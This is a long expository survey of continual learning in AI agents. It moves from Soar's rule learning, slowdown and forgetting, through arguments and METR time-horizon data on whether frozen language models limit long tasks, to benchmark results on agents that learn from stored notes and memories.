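Derbinsky and colleagues tested more than 100 cues across three video games, 44 problems from 12 planning domains, a robot that explores a building, and a language task of working out which sense of a word applies. They ran agents for hours to days on a server with a 2.26 GHz Xeon processor and 48 gigabytes of memory, and at regular intervals they timed each cue 100 times. Their limit was 50 milliseconds, which they regarded as fast enough for games, robots and interacting with people. A companion paper, *A Multi-Domain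 Evaluation of Scaling in a General Episodic Memory* (2012), covers the same domains and examines which properties of a task and a cue affect speed. In the progress review *Extending Semantic and Episodic Memory to Support Robust Decision Making* (2013), Laird summarised the findings as no significant slowdown for many cues and tasks over tens of millions of episodes.

With one of the robot's cues, the longest search exceeded the 50-millisecond limit in under 12 hours. The robot explored a building with 100 offices and then patrolled it, setting itself one doorway after another as a destination. The cue was used to find the most recent episode in which the destination was doorway number 5, which the robot could use to recall its progress towards that goal. Every new destination partly matched the cue, so as the patrol went on, Soar had to examine more partial matches before it reached the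 right episode.

Derbinsky and colleagues also tested a modified algorithm that builds the index for a search piece by piece, adding facts as they become relevant and dropping them when obsolete. During the patrol, search time grew 4.9 times more slowly than with the old version. Storage was also more than 50 per cent faster, so the robot recorded nearly 109 million episodes in its 12 hours, compared with 58 million before. They calculated that the new version would stay within the limit for nearly 694 million episodes, or a little over three days at the robot's pace.

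The robot would reach the limit of 694 million episodes in only three days because it was recording about 2,500 a second. At 20 a second, an agent meant to run for months would take 400 days to reach it, if new destinations came up equally often per episode. These estimates extrapolate from a 12-hour run, and the search time was still growing. The new algorithm only postpones the point at which searching with this cue becomes too slow.

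### Forgetting rules that go unused

Faster search lets an agent keep more rules, but much of what Soar learns is never needed again. Only 10.3 per cent of Dispatcher-Soar's rules fired on a later problem. Doorenbos and colleagues point out that this figure overstates the waste, because rules learned on the last few problems had little chance to be reused. Some rules were also unnecessary because they duplicated others that fired earlier in the same line of reasoning.

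Kennedy and De Jong counted how often Soar used its learned rules in longer runs of three other systems. One solved simple physics problems, one learned to classify chess endgames from examples, and the third, TankSoar, controlled a tank in a simulated battle.

| | Physics | Chess endgames | TankSoar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules learned | 1,373 | 500 | 4,437 |
| Used at least once | 756 | 228 | 2,591 |
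| Used more than ten times | 31 | 66 | 1,130 |

Roughly half the rules never fired. Recent rules accounted for most firings in the physics problems, but rules from every part of the run continued to fire occasionally, so an agent that kept only its newest rules would have lost some it needed.

Kennedy and De Jong also asked whether learning ever stops. Allen Newell had expected it to continue indefinitely. In a world of three toy blocks with 169 possible problems, Soar stopped learning new rules after 11 to 139 problems, depending on the run. With four blocks and 5,329 possible problems, it stopped after at most 76. The rules were general enough to cover situations the agent hadn't met. Dispatcher-Soar kept learning at a steady rate because its designers never gave it the same problem twice, but nine of its 20 areas of reasoning stopped producing rules at some point in 6,550 problems. The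 more advanced version of the tank was still learning after 100,000 actions, though at a falling rate. How fast rules accumulate therefore depends on how much novelty the agent meets, and the nine-hour estimate for 100,000 rules assumes that the novelty never runs out.

A new rule's usefulness is hard to predict. Minton's PRODIGY estimated the value of each new rule from the example that had produced it. Of 69 rules it judged worth keeping, only 19 proved useful when Minton measured their effects. Kennedy and De Jong therefore let Soar learn everything, and in TankSoar they deleted any learned rule that had gone 5,000 decision cycles without firing. Over ten runs, the tank took significantly less total time to choose 10,000 actions than when it kept every rule.

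The tank could relearn any deleted rule by working out the answer from scratch, because its original, hand-written rules were exempt from deletion. The 5,000-cycle cutoff suited the tank's battles, but at 50 milliseconds a cycle it lasts just over four minutes. A robot that visits one office every Friday would lose its shortcut within minutes of each visit and have to work it out again a week later. Kennedy and De Jong chose the cutoff by plotting how many uses a given value would have missed, and someone would have to repeat that for each kind of work.

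Later work on Soar replaced the fixed gap with activation, which depends on how often a rule has fired as well as how recently. A rule that has fired a thousand times can therefore go unused for longer before the agent removes it than one that has fired once. Laird's 2013 review reports that the same algorithm can manage both learned rules and the contents of working memory. He calls the aim competence-preserving, meaning that the agent should drop only what it can get back. For example, a fact removed from working memory may still be available in semantic memory. Trimming working memory also helps episodic memory, since every episode records what working memory held.

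In Newell's theory, an agent keeps everything it learns. Kennedy and De Jong conclude that this claim should be reconsidered and that forgetting may be a basic part of cognition.

### Rules that are wrong

None of these measurements covers the harm from learning something false. The 38 per cent of Dispatcher-Soar's rules that recorded database answers could remain after the facts behind them change, like the hallway robot's preference for the left door. Doorenbos and colleagues measured speed and don't report what happens when the database changes.

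A rule can also be over-general, meaning its conditions omit something that matters. Chunking builds the conditions from whatever the original reasoning examined and replaces particular objects with variables so that the rule covers similar cases. Suppose a robot works out that it can take a parcel up the stairs and never considers the weight, because all its parcels so far have been light. Its new rule sends every parcel up the stairs, however heavy. Without the rule, the robot would reason afresh about the next parcel, and by then it might know that weight matters.

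The agent can't find and delete the bad rule because chunking, as Tambe and colleagues describe it, only adds rules, and the agent has no access to the ones it has. It can instead learn a new rule that rejects the stairs for heavy parcels and overrules the old one, which remains. The chess system in Kennedy and De Jong's study uses a similar approach. When an example comes up again, the system writes a more specific rule and prefers it to the general one. This approach works if the agent receives feedback that exposes the mistake.

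Forgetting doesn't solve the problem of false rules, because Soar decides what to forget by how often a rule is used. It will keep a false rule that fires every day and discard correct rules that the agent seldom needs. False rules are also harder to detect than slow ones. An engineer can find a slow rule by timing the agent, but a false rule may make the agent faster, since recalling a wrong answer from memory takes less time than getting the right one from the database.

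### Agents with learning switched off

Laird describes chunking as automatic, meaning that the agent can't choose whether to do it, but the people who run the agent can turn it off. Other Soar researchers told Kennedy and De Jong that many of them did so. They were modelling some aspect of how people solve problems, and they turned chunking off because it made Soar's behaviour hard to understand, not because of speed. An agent that writes a rule every few cycles won't behave the same way on two runs of the same experiment, and when it does something odd, the researcher has to find out whether her own program or something the agent learned caused it.

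This evidence is informal, and Kennedy and De Jong give no numbers, but the people who knew Soar best often preferred to use it without its central learning mechanism.

Lawrence Holder suggested a compromise in the early 1990s, in which the agent would learn until its performance reached a peak or a desired level and then shut down its learning component. This protects the gains without adding further overhead, and it resembles how developers now train a language model and freeze it for release. Doorenbos objected that such methods avoid the slowdown by preventing an agent from ever acquiring large amounts of knowledge. Holder's approach suits an agent whose problems have stopped changing, like the one with three toy blocks. Dispatcher-Soar would have lost the improvement it was still making towards the end of its 200 problems.

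### What carries over to neural networks

Matching time is a problem only for systems that store knowledge as separate rules. Training a neural network changes the values of its weights but not their number, so the network takes as long to process a given text after a million updates as it did before the first. It also has no individual rules that could be slow to check. But an update can take far more computation than writing a rule, and it can damage earlier abilities. Soar doesn't have the second problem in the same form, because a new chunk may overrule an old one but leaves it intact.

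Language agents that keep notes are closer to Soar. A note in the context takes up room and processing time even when it is irrelevant to the task, much like an irrelevant rule before Doorenbos introduced unlinking. Claude Code caps this overhead by limiting how much of its notes it loads at the start of a session, and it leaves more detailed files closed until the agent needs them, which lets it skip irrelevant ones. An agent that searches a large store of past sessions has the same difficulty the patrolling robot had with doorway number 5, because the more often it has done similar work, the more nearly matching sessions it has to sort through.

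Any agent that has to keep up with its surroundings must learn without pushing a step past its time limit. For a network that trains while it works, the limit would have to cover both the response and the update, or the training would have to run in parallel and deliver its results later. Tambe and colleagues first set the maximum amount of computation, then accepted what they could no longer express. A designer could do the same by capping the size of a notes file or the number of weights an update may change.

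Selective forgetting can be applied to notes with little change. The harness can count how often the agent opens each note and remove the ones it doesn't use. GitHub's 28-day expiry is simpler because it depends only on age, but Kennedy and De Jong's data suggest that age is a poor guide, since some of Soar's oldest rules were still firing at the end of a run. The tank could also rebuild any rule it lost from knowledge that was protected from deletion. A language agent can recover some lost notes this way, such as the fact that its tests need Redis, but not a preference that a user mentioned once.

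No comparable method exists for neural network weights. Each lesson is spread over many weights that also store other lessons, so an engineer can't count how often the network uses a lesson or delete it without affecting others. She can remove a whole adapter, or go back to an earlier copy of the model and lose everything it has learned since.

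## Arguments and trend data on whether frozen models limit long tasks

Freezing a model avoids the drawbacks of learning that Soar's researchers measured, but it may also prevent the model from improving with practice. Researchers disagree about how much that matters for work lasting weeks or months. Most of the evidence consists of arguments. The main measurements come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and show that newer frozen models can complete much longer tasks than those of early 2025.

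### Six months on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) reports spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show. He asked them to tidy transcripts, choose clips to post and co-write essays, all short tasks with text as input and output, and rated the models five out of ten. He says a model may start out better than the average person, but the models didn't improve, while his human editors did by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked. He concludes that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice.

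The models did improve within a session. After Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its next suggestions could be good, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. Session summaries preserved only part of it. Claude Code would often undo an optimisation it had worked out with Patel, because the summary left out why they had made it.

Patel compares this to a saxophone teacher who lets each beginner try once, writes down what went wrong, and has the next beginner read the notes before playing. No one learns to play from the notes, however good they become.

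The analogy is persuasive for skills that people can't put into words. But the repository agent's discovery about Redis fits in one sentence, and an agent that reads that sentence has everything it needs. Patel expects summaries to work better in software engineering, where much of the work is already text. How widely his argument applies therefore depends on how much of a job resembles playing an instrument, and his only evidence on that is his own experience.

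Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025) that something other than learning limited models in most useful tasks. In software engineering, he wrote, they couldn't match a person given three hours, usually because they were bad agents or got confused. He thought learning might well be the limit for Patel's podcast work, but he expected ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning to solve that problem. He said nobody had yet turned this into an easy product feature.

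### Fitting six months into a context window

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel opposes the view that agents could learn a job without changes to their weights. People often say that a new employee takes six months or more to become productive on balance. According to this view, an agent that could keep those six months in its context would not need weight changes, provided models kept getting better at learning from context.

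Suppose an agent reads and writes 50,000 tokens an hour, 8 hours a day, for 120 working days, or roughly six months:

$$50{,}000 \times 8 \times 120 = 48{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

According to Transformer, several companies offered context windows of 1 to 2 million tokens around the start of 2026. Two million tokens is about 25 novels, and at that rate the agent's six months would fill 600 novels.

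| Context window | Working days it holds in full | Tokens per past hour if it must cover all 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.5 | 1,042 |
| 2 million | 5 | 2,083 |
| 10 million | 25 | 10,417 |
| 48 million | 120 | 50,000 |

With a window of 2 million tokens, the agent would have to cut its record to a twenty-fourth of its length, leaving a few pages for each hour of work and no room for the current task. This result is sensitive to the assumed hourly rate. At 2,000 tokens an hour, the full six months would come to 1.92 million tokens and just fit.

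Most of the record isn't worth keeping. An agent that runs the same tests 50 times has little use for 50 logs, and an employee doesn't remember every line she read in six months. The hard part is choosing what to keep, such as the reason behind Patel's optimisation. Saving everything outside the context would take only about 200 megabytes, but the agent would then have to realise there was something to search for.

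A larger window also helps only if the model can use it well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that models may do worse on contexts longer than those they were trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't automatically carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. He also argues that people compress experience as they learn, which helps them generalise. On that view, even a 48-million-token window would fall short, because it would hold the experience without turning it into a skill. Someone who expects context to suffice would answer that a good enough model can work out the general lesson each time it reads the record.

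### Whether training can teach persistence

Patel says AI companies are betting that persistence is a general skill. They use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, and hope that millions of such tasks will teach a model to make progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Patel estimates that models learn from examples during training a millionth as efficiently as people do. But a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so how fast the model learns within a session matters more to users. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects scaling alone to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

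Patel objects that this kind of training needs tasks that a company can replay. A thousand copies of an agent can try to add the same feature to identical copies of a repository, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout, and nobody can rerun an election to find out which decision won it. He thinks this helps explain why models have been slower to learn to use ordinary software than to write code, even though a program can check the results of both.

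Patel gives a smaller example in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist told him that her work had recently included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the laboratory's next small task, whereas a person can learn both from a colleague's explanation.

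One reader suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that practice in enough different environments might itself teach a model how to learn. The reader proposed testing whether models trained in more environments learn unfamiliar tasks faster after release, without further training. If they do, and the effect grows with more environments, the companies' bet looks much better.

Greenblatt thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. He thinks models do this worse because they judge their own results less reliably and learn less from each case, but he regards both as differences of degree and says models are improving at both. In his account, the model's weights still change through work, so he disagrees with Patel more about how hard this is than about whether it would be useful.

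### A world larger than the model

Rich Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed start from a more general premise, the big world hypothesis. It holds that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment", as quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Javed gave an early talk on the hypothesis at Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta.

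Sutton argues in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) that no agent can hold a complete model of the world, because the world contains many other agents. Everything an agent knows is therefore a severe approximation. An approximation that suits one part of the world will be poor elsewhere, so the agent does best by continually refitting its knowledge to the part it is in. Javed gives the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk by watching their feet. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem as one of limited storage, in which a small agent has to choose which information to take in, keep and discard.

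Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, turn the argument into mathematics. They place the agent inside its environment, as part of one larger computation. Their example of such an environment is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and can imitate any computer. The environment then always has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent grows. They give the agent a goal called interactivity, which in their experiments amounts to

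$$\text{interactivity} = \text{error}_{\text{stopped}} - \text{error}_{\text{learning}}$$

The first term measures how badly an agent predicts its experience if it has stopped learning, and the second measures how badly it predicts if it continues to learn. An agent scores well by seeking experiences it can't yet predict but can learn to predict. Lewandowski and colleagues show that any agent that stops learning in this setting is suboptimal.

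The result depends heavily on the goal. If the goal measures what continued learning adds, an agent that stops learning is bound to do worse, but fixing a bug is a different goal. The experiments also complicate the case for continual updates, because a network can keep updating without continuing to benefit. Deep nonlinear networks, the family that includes language models, struggled to sustain interactivity, while simpler linear networks sustained more of it as they grew.

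*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, according to which different networks converge on a shared model of reality as they improve. If the platonic hypothesis is right, a large enough model with varied enough training could handle new situations without further learning.

Even if Sutton is right about the size of the world, an agent can adapt without changing its weights. Javed accepts that new context changes a model's state and therefore its predictions, though he doesn't count this as learning. Lewandowski and colleagues formally define an agent's internal state as whatever it carries from one step to the next, which could include a notes file as well as weights. An agent can also look things up, so the repository agent can open files instead of memorising the code. The big-world argument is therefore strong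 against an agent that stops adapting altogether, but much weaker against a frozen model that keeps good records.

### Who decides what a system learns

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, object that people decide what current AI learns. Engineers collect and filter the data, choose the objective for each phase of training and rebuild the model when conditions change. A language model spends a long phase predicting text and then a separate one on reinforcement learning, an order engineers settled by trial and error. By contrast, a toddler with a new toy switches freely between trying it, watching another child and following instructions. Dupoux and colleagues think this dependence on engineers may explain some failures after release, since real situations keep changing and producing rare cases that no training set covers.

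The proposed architecture has three parts. System A learns from observation, for instance by predicting the next word or video frame. It handles large amounts of data well, but it can't choose which data to seek next and has difficulty distinguishing causes from correlations. System B learns from action, through trial, error and reward. It can discover new solutions, but it needs a great many attempts and a clear measure of success. System A's predictions can let System B plan instead of trying everything, and System B's actions can produce informative data for System A.

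System M controls when System A and System B run and what each learns from. It monitors a few summary signals, such as prediction error and uncertainty, but doesn't process images or motor commands itself. Based on these signals, it opens or closes the connections between the two systems and a memory of past episodes. If a robot had just entered an unfamiliar building, high prediction error might lead System M to start exploration and send the results to System A for learning. Once the error fell, System M could switch the robot to a delivery task. Later it could disconnect the motors and replay the day's episodes, much as an animal's brain does in sleep.

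Soar's designers had avoided a separate process for deciding when to learn, partly because that process would also have to be taught. Dupoux and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing a System M that stays fixed throughout the agent's life. A search modelled on evolution would design it in advance. The Indian Express's *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes a search that covers millions of simulated lifetimes and favours agents that learn quickly in varied surroundings. This would take enormous computing power and very fast simulators.

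Dupoux and colleagues call the design a blueprint and leave the full specification of System M to future work. They describe fairly how companies train models, but they don't show that agents fail at long tasks because of the engineers' role. A company that retrains its model every few months is also adapting it, though slowly and for all users at once. AI agents might even take over the engineers' work. A reader of Patel's December essay imagined tens of thousands of copies of a model noticing a skill they lacked, building environments to practise it and training the next version. The reader suggested that together they might learn a new job faster than a person, even if they needed a thousand times as much data, but that this wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

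### What METR's time horizons measure

METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

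That is at least a sixteenfold rise in little more than a year. The comparison is rough, because METR corrected its method in March 2026 and lowered the values of recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It described its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust, and appears to have published no newer value by early September.

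None of these models changed its weights during a task, so the trend is good evidence that frozen models are getting better at using what they learn within a task. It also supports Greenblatt's reply to Patel, because models went from failing at three-hour jobs to often completing two-day ones without lasting learning. The lack of lasting learning therefore can't have been the main obstacle to self-contained work of that length.

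The trend is weaker evidence about a six-month job. At 50,000 tokens an hour, 16 hours of work comes to 800,000 tokens, which fits in a context window of 1 million. A model may use more or fewer tokens than that for an hour of human work, but on this estimate horizons have so far grown within a range where an agent can keep nearly all of its work in context. Six months is 960 working hours, 60 times as long, and at the same rate would take 48 million tokens, enough to fill 48 of today's windows. If horizons kept doubling roughly every four months, the pace Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), they would reach 960 hours in about two years.

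More importantly, METR's tasks are separate, so what an agent discovers during one doesn't help it with the next. The person it is compared with also lacks months of experience in the same workplace. A time horizon therefore compares the model with a skilled newcomer, while Patel's complaint is about what happens after the newcomer's first week.

Suppose two agents each do 100 similar tasks in one repository. The first takes 60 minutes per task. The second takes 90 minutes on its first task, improves steadily to 30 minutes by the fiftieth and stays there. A test with separate tasks would rank the first agent higher. Over the whole series, the first would need 100 hours and the second about 75. Only a benchmark with a sequence of related tasks can measure that difference.

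### Forecasts and how they have fared

In August 2025, Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The publication Transformer reports both remarks but doesn't describe the evidence.

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. An author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, replied that his even-odds date was the end of 2028. In the scenario, companies fine-tune their models on new experience every week, then every day, before they find a better method.

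The four-year gap comes mostly from a disagreement about automated research. The *AI 2027* author expects AI systems to speed up AI research so much that ideas that would otherwise come in 2032 arrive years earlier. Patel finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability. A reader of his December essay argued that AI systems would only have to speed up ordinary research by writing the code and analysing the experiments, which might reduce fifteen years of work to three.

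Douglas's forecast had not come true by late November 2026. In August, Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from the Dwarkesh Podcast, still described continual learning as yet to arrive. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November study in which a model edited some of its own weights. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on held-out maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. But every session began from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, and the newspaper found no independent replication. Inc. Russia reports on Synapse, a Georgia Tech method for training new facts into a finished model. Its developers haven't yet tested whether it can keep a model continuously up to date.

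People can disagree about what counts as "satisfying." Javed counts the coding company Cursor as an example of continual learning because it updates two of its models with data from many users. But he calls this method inefficient for a user who wants to teach a model something specific, since her lessons compete with everyone else's. Patel's video editor would require learning from one user's stream of experience without damaging earlier knowledge, which Javed says is still an unsolved algorithmic problem.

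In a more cautious forecast from December 2025, Patel expected a company to release something in 2026 that it would call continual learning, and human-level learning to take another five to ten years. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that lasting changes to weights may be closer than most people assume.

Frozen models can still have large effects in the meantime. Patel estimated in 2025 that if progress stopped, existing AI would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar employment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also quoted in Transformer, thinks models at roughly their current level would transform the world even without continual learning.

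### Results that would separate the two views

Few of these writers say what would change their minds, but their arguments imply different results:

| Measurement | If frozen models with good records are enough | If the lack of lasting learning is a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at picking up unfamiliar tasks after release | Keeps rising as companies train in more environments | Levels off, especially for work that nobody can simulate |
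| Performance on the hundredth task in one workplace | Matches that of an agent whose weights have changed | Falls behind, most of all in skills that are hard to describe |
| Time horizons for work too long for one context window | Continue to rise at a similar rate | Rise more slowly |
| Benefit of further learning as models get larger | Shrinks, because the model already knows enough | Remains, because the world is still much larger |

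A slower rise in time horizons would be hard to interpret, because poor summaries or a shortage of suitable tasks could also cause it. Comparing agents on their hundredth task is a more direct test, provided that researchers also run a copy of the agent and erase the copy's records after every task. If the copy improves just as much, the later tasks were easier.

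## Experiments with frozen models that learn through stored experience

Several research groups have tested whether an agent with a frozen model does better on later tasks when it keeps its records than when it loses them. Their runs last hours or days rather than months, but they provide some data for a debate that has mostly gone on without it.

### From a failed attempt to a stored lesson

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave two frozen models 97 banking tasks, four times each. Most systems that learn from stored experience go through a similar series of steps:

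1. The agent attempts a task. It talks to a simulated customer, searches about 700 policy documents and changes records in a database.
2. Feedback arrives once the conversation is over. A program compares the database with the correct final state and reports success or failure. In one version of the experiment, an agent that failed also receives the correct sequence of actions.
3. The same model reviews the conversation and condenses it into one rule. An invented example is "When a frequent traveller wants cash back and no annual fee, open card B."
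4. The memory system filters out harmful or low-quality rules, merges duplicates and saves the rest. It files each rule under a question that a future agent might ask.
5. In a later conversation, the agent searches the memory. The harness reminds it to do so but never inserts a rule itself.
6. The agent makes its next attempt with the rule in its context and its weights unchanged.

A lesson can get lost at any of these steps. The result "failed" doesn't identify the mistake, the model may draw the wrong rule from it, and a later search may miss the rule. Tablan's team guarded against some of these problems. If an agent knows only that it failed, the system lets it record what to avoid but not what to do instead, because the agent has no evidence about what would have worked. The system also discards anything the agent tries to save during a conversation, so a mistake the agent is confident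 about can't enter the memory before the result is known.

### What agents store and when they write it

Stored experience can be a raw record of every action and result, a shorter written lesson drawn from that record, or a set of edited instructions. The harness loads the instructions for every task, so the agent doesn't have to search for them, but a bad edit affects all later work.

These approaches also store what they learn at different points in the agent's loop. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them, including Mem0, which extracts short memories automatically, and ACE, which maintains a playbook of advice. *Continual Learning, Not Training* (Jaglan and Barnes, 2025) introduces ATLAS, in which a stronger model advises a weaker one and the system saves the advice in "pamphlets". GEPA rewrites an agent's instructions, tests the variants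 and keeps the best one.

| System | What it stores | When it writes | What the model sees later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every message, action and result | Every step | All of it, until the context window is full |
| Notepad | The model's own notes | Every step | The whole notepad |
| Mem0 | Short extracted memories | Every step | The ten most relevant memories |
| ACE | A playbook of advice | After each task | The playbook |
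| Banking memory | One rule per conversation | After each task | Whatever the agent's search finds |
| ATLAS | Pamphlets of advice | After each task | Pamphlets from similar tasks |
| GEPA | A rewritten set of instructions | After testing variants on a batch of examples | The whole set |

Systems that write notes after a task do so partly because they can then record whether the attempt worked. A note written during a task can record what the agent saw, but often not whether its plan was good.

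### Measuring learning as a difference

A rising score may only mean that the later tasks were easier, and a high one that the model had the ability from the start. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice on the same tasks, once with its accumulated state and once starting fresh every time. The gain on task $t$ is

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{with state}} - r_t^{\text{without state}}$$

where $r_t$ is the score on that task. To compare systems that start from different levels, they divide the average gain by the room the system had to improve:

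$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\bar r^{\text{with state}} - \bar r^{\text{without state}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{without state}}}$$

Suppose agent A averages 0.80 out of 1 on a series of database questions, and still averages 0.80 when its memory is wiped before each question. Agent B averages 0.50 with its memory and 0.30 without. A scores higher but gains nothing from its memory, while B gains 0.20 out of a possible 0.70, or about 29 per cent. Only B has learned from experience, although A is still the better choice for answering a single question.

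Something similar happened in a task about predicting survival from a fictional disease. GPT-5.4 with its full history had the highest total score of any system, 0.957, but it scored 0.994 without the history, a difference well within the noise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the lowest score, −0.784, but the largest gain, because it scored −1.579 without its earlier notes. In the full-history set-up, the same model scored 0.577 without any history. Most of the notepad system's apparent learning was therefore a partial recovery from an unusually low starting score, which is why a gain is hard to interpret without the total score.

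### Full history against dedicated memory systems

Asawa and colleagues built six series of tasks, each with a hidden pattern that an agent could discover only by working through the tasks. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that has obscure column names and lists electronics prices in cents but other prices in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 queries per question, and a correct answer scores higher if it took fewer queries. An agent that remembers the layout needs fewer queries, but the database changes after question 20, which makes some of what the agent remembers wrong. The other series involve 90 scans of radio channels, 19 bug fixes in two code repositories, 20 rounds of survival estimates, 120 hands of poker and 12 years of furniture sales forecasts. Two or three experts in the relevant field reviewed each series.

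Most systems ran five times on every series. The table gives results for three of the models. A score of zero matches GPT-5.4 without memory, and 100 is the maximum. Gain is the normalised gain defined above, and the cost covers one run of all six series.

| Model | Memory | Score (%) | Gain (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 19.0 | 23.9 | $38.60 |
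| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5 | 18.2 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 6.6 | 14.6 | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 4.6 | 8.6 | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0 | 7.8 | $14.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | −5.6 | 6.2 | $15.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | −0.2 | 9.4 | $13.30 |

The best result came from the simplest method, which was to keep the full history without summarising it. Asawa's team conclude that this outperforms dedicated memory systems, but the results in their table are more mixed. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched full history on gain at the same cost, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad than with full history. The estimate for GPT-5.4 with full history is also uncertain by about nine points either way. A safer reading is that paying for a memory system doesn't reliably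 increase learning. ACE cost more than three times as much as full history and gained less than half as much.

The timing of memory writes doesn't explain the ranking. Mem0 and the notepad both write on every step, but Mem0 gained 20.2 per cent with GPT-5.4, while the notepad gained 7.8 per cent, about the same as ACE, which writes once per task. The notepad's result shows that a language agent can write on every step and still learn little. The systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of writing more often.

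The bug-fixing series is the closest match to the case of the agent that needed Redis for its tests, and the gains in that series were small. Mem0 had the largest gain, an average of 0.16 per bug on a scale from 0 to 1. For a bug the agent would have fixed anyway, that is equivalent to saving about six steps out of a limit of 40. Four of the 12 systems did worse with their memories than without them.

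A full history takes more computation to read as it grows. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) notes that the total text read can grow with the square of the number of tasks. If each task adds 1,000 tokens and the agent reads the whole record once per task, it reads about 5 million tokens of history over 100 tasks. Over 1,000 tasks it reads about 500 million, and by the end the record fills a million-token context window. The paper proposes letting the store grow while limiting how much of it the model reads at once. The agent then has to choose what to read, which it doesn't have to do when it reads the full history.

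### Learning from verdicts and corrections

In the banking experiment, memory helped both models. Mistral Large, an open-weight model, succeeded in 6.4 per cent of its attempts without memory, 10.3 per cent when it learned only from pass-or-fail verdicts, and 17.0 per cent when it also received corrections after failures. Corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once.

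The improvement appeared when tasks were repeated. On the first of four attempts, Mistral Large solved six of the 97 tasks without memory, five with verdicts and nine with corrections, differences small enough to be due to chance. By the fourth attempt, it solved 14 with verdicts and 23 with corrections. Of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory, it solved 22 at least once with corrections and five with verdicts alone.

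One objection is that the agent was storing answers, since after a failure it received the correct actions for a task it was about to see again. Tablan's team reply that the simulated customer varies the conversation each time, and that the agent must recognise when a rule applies. They also gave each model the rules the other had written. Mistral Large's score rose to 28.9 per cent with Claude's rules, well above its score with its own, and Claude's score rose to 31.4 per cent with Mistral's rules. This shows that one model can use another's rules, but the test still used the same 97 tasks.

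The first attempts are better evidence on this point. The agent tried every task once before repeating any, so by the later tasks its memory held dozens of lessons from earlier ones. Those lessons didn't noticeably improve first attempts in either model. The team suggest that the tasks are largely independent, each depending on its own rule. The experiment therefore supports using notes for recurring cases, which make up much of customer service work, but it gives little reason to think the agents became better at banking in general.

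### Advice from a stronger model

ATLAS answered 98 questions about a simulated cyberattack, with GPT-5 as the teacher and the smaller GPT-5-mini as the student. In one case the student gave an unverified answer about which account was behind suspicious activity. The teacher advised it to list the relevant tables before naming anyone, and the system saved this advice in a pamphlet. On its next try, with the pamphlet in its context, the student listed the tables, joined the right ones and found the account.

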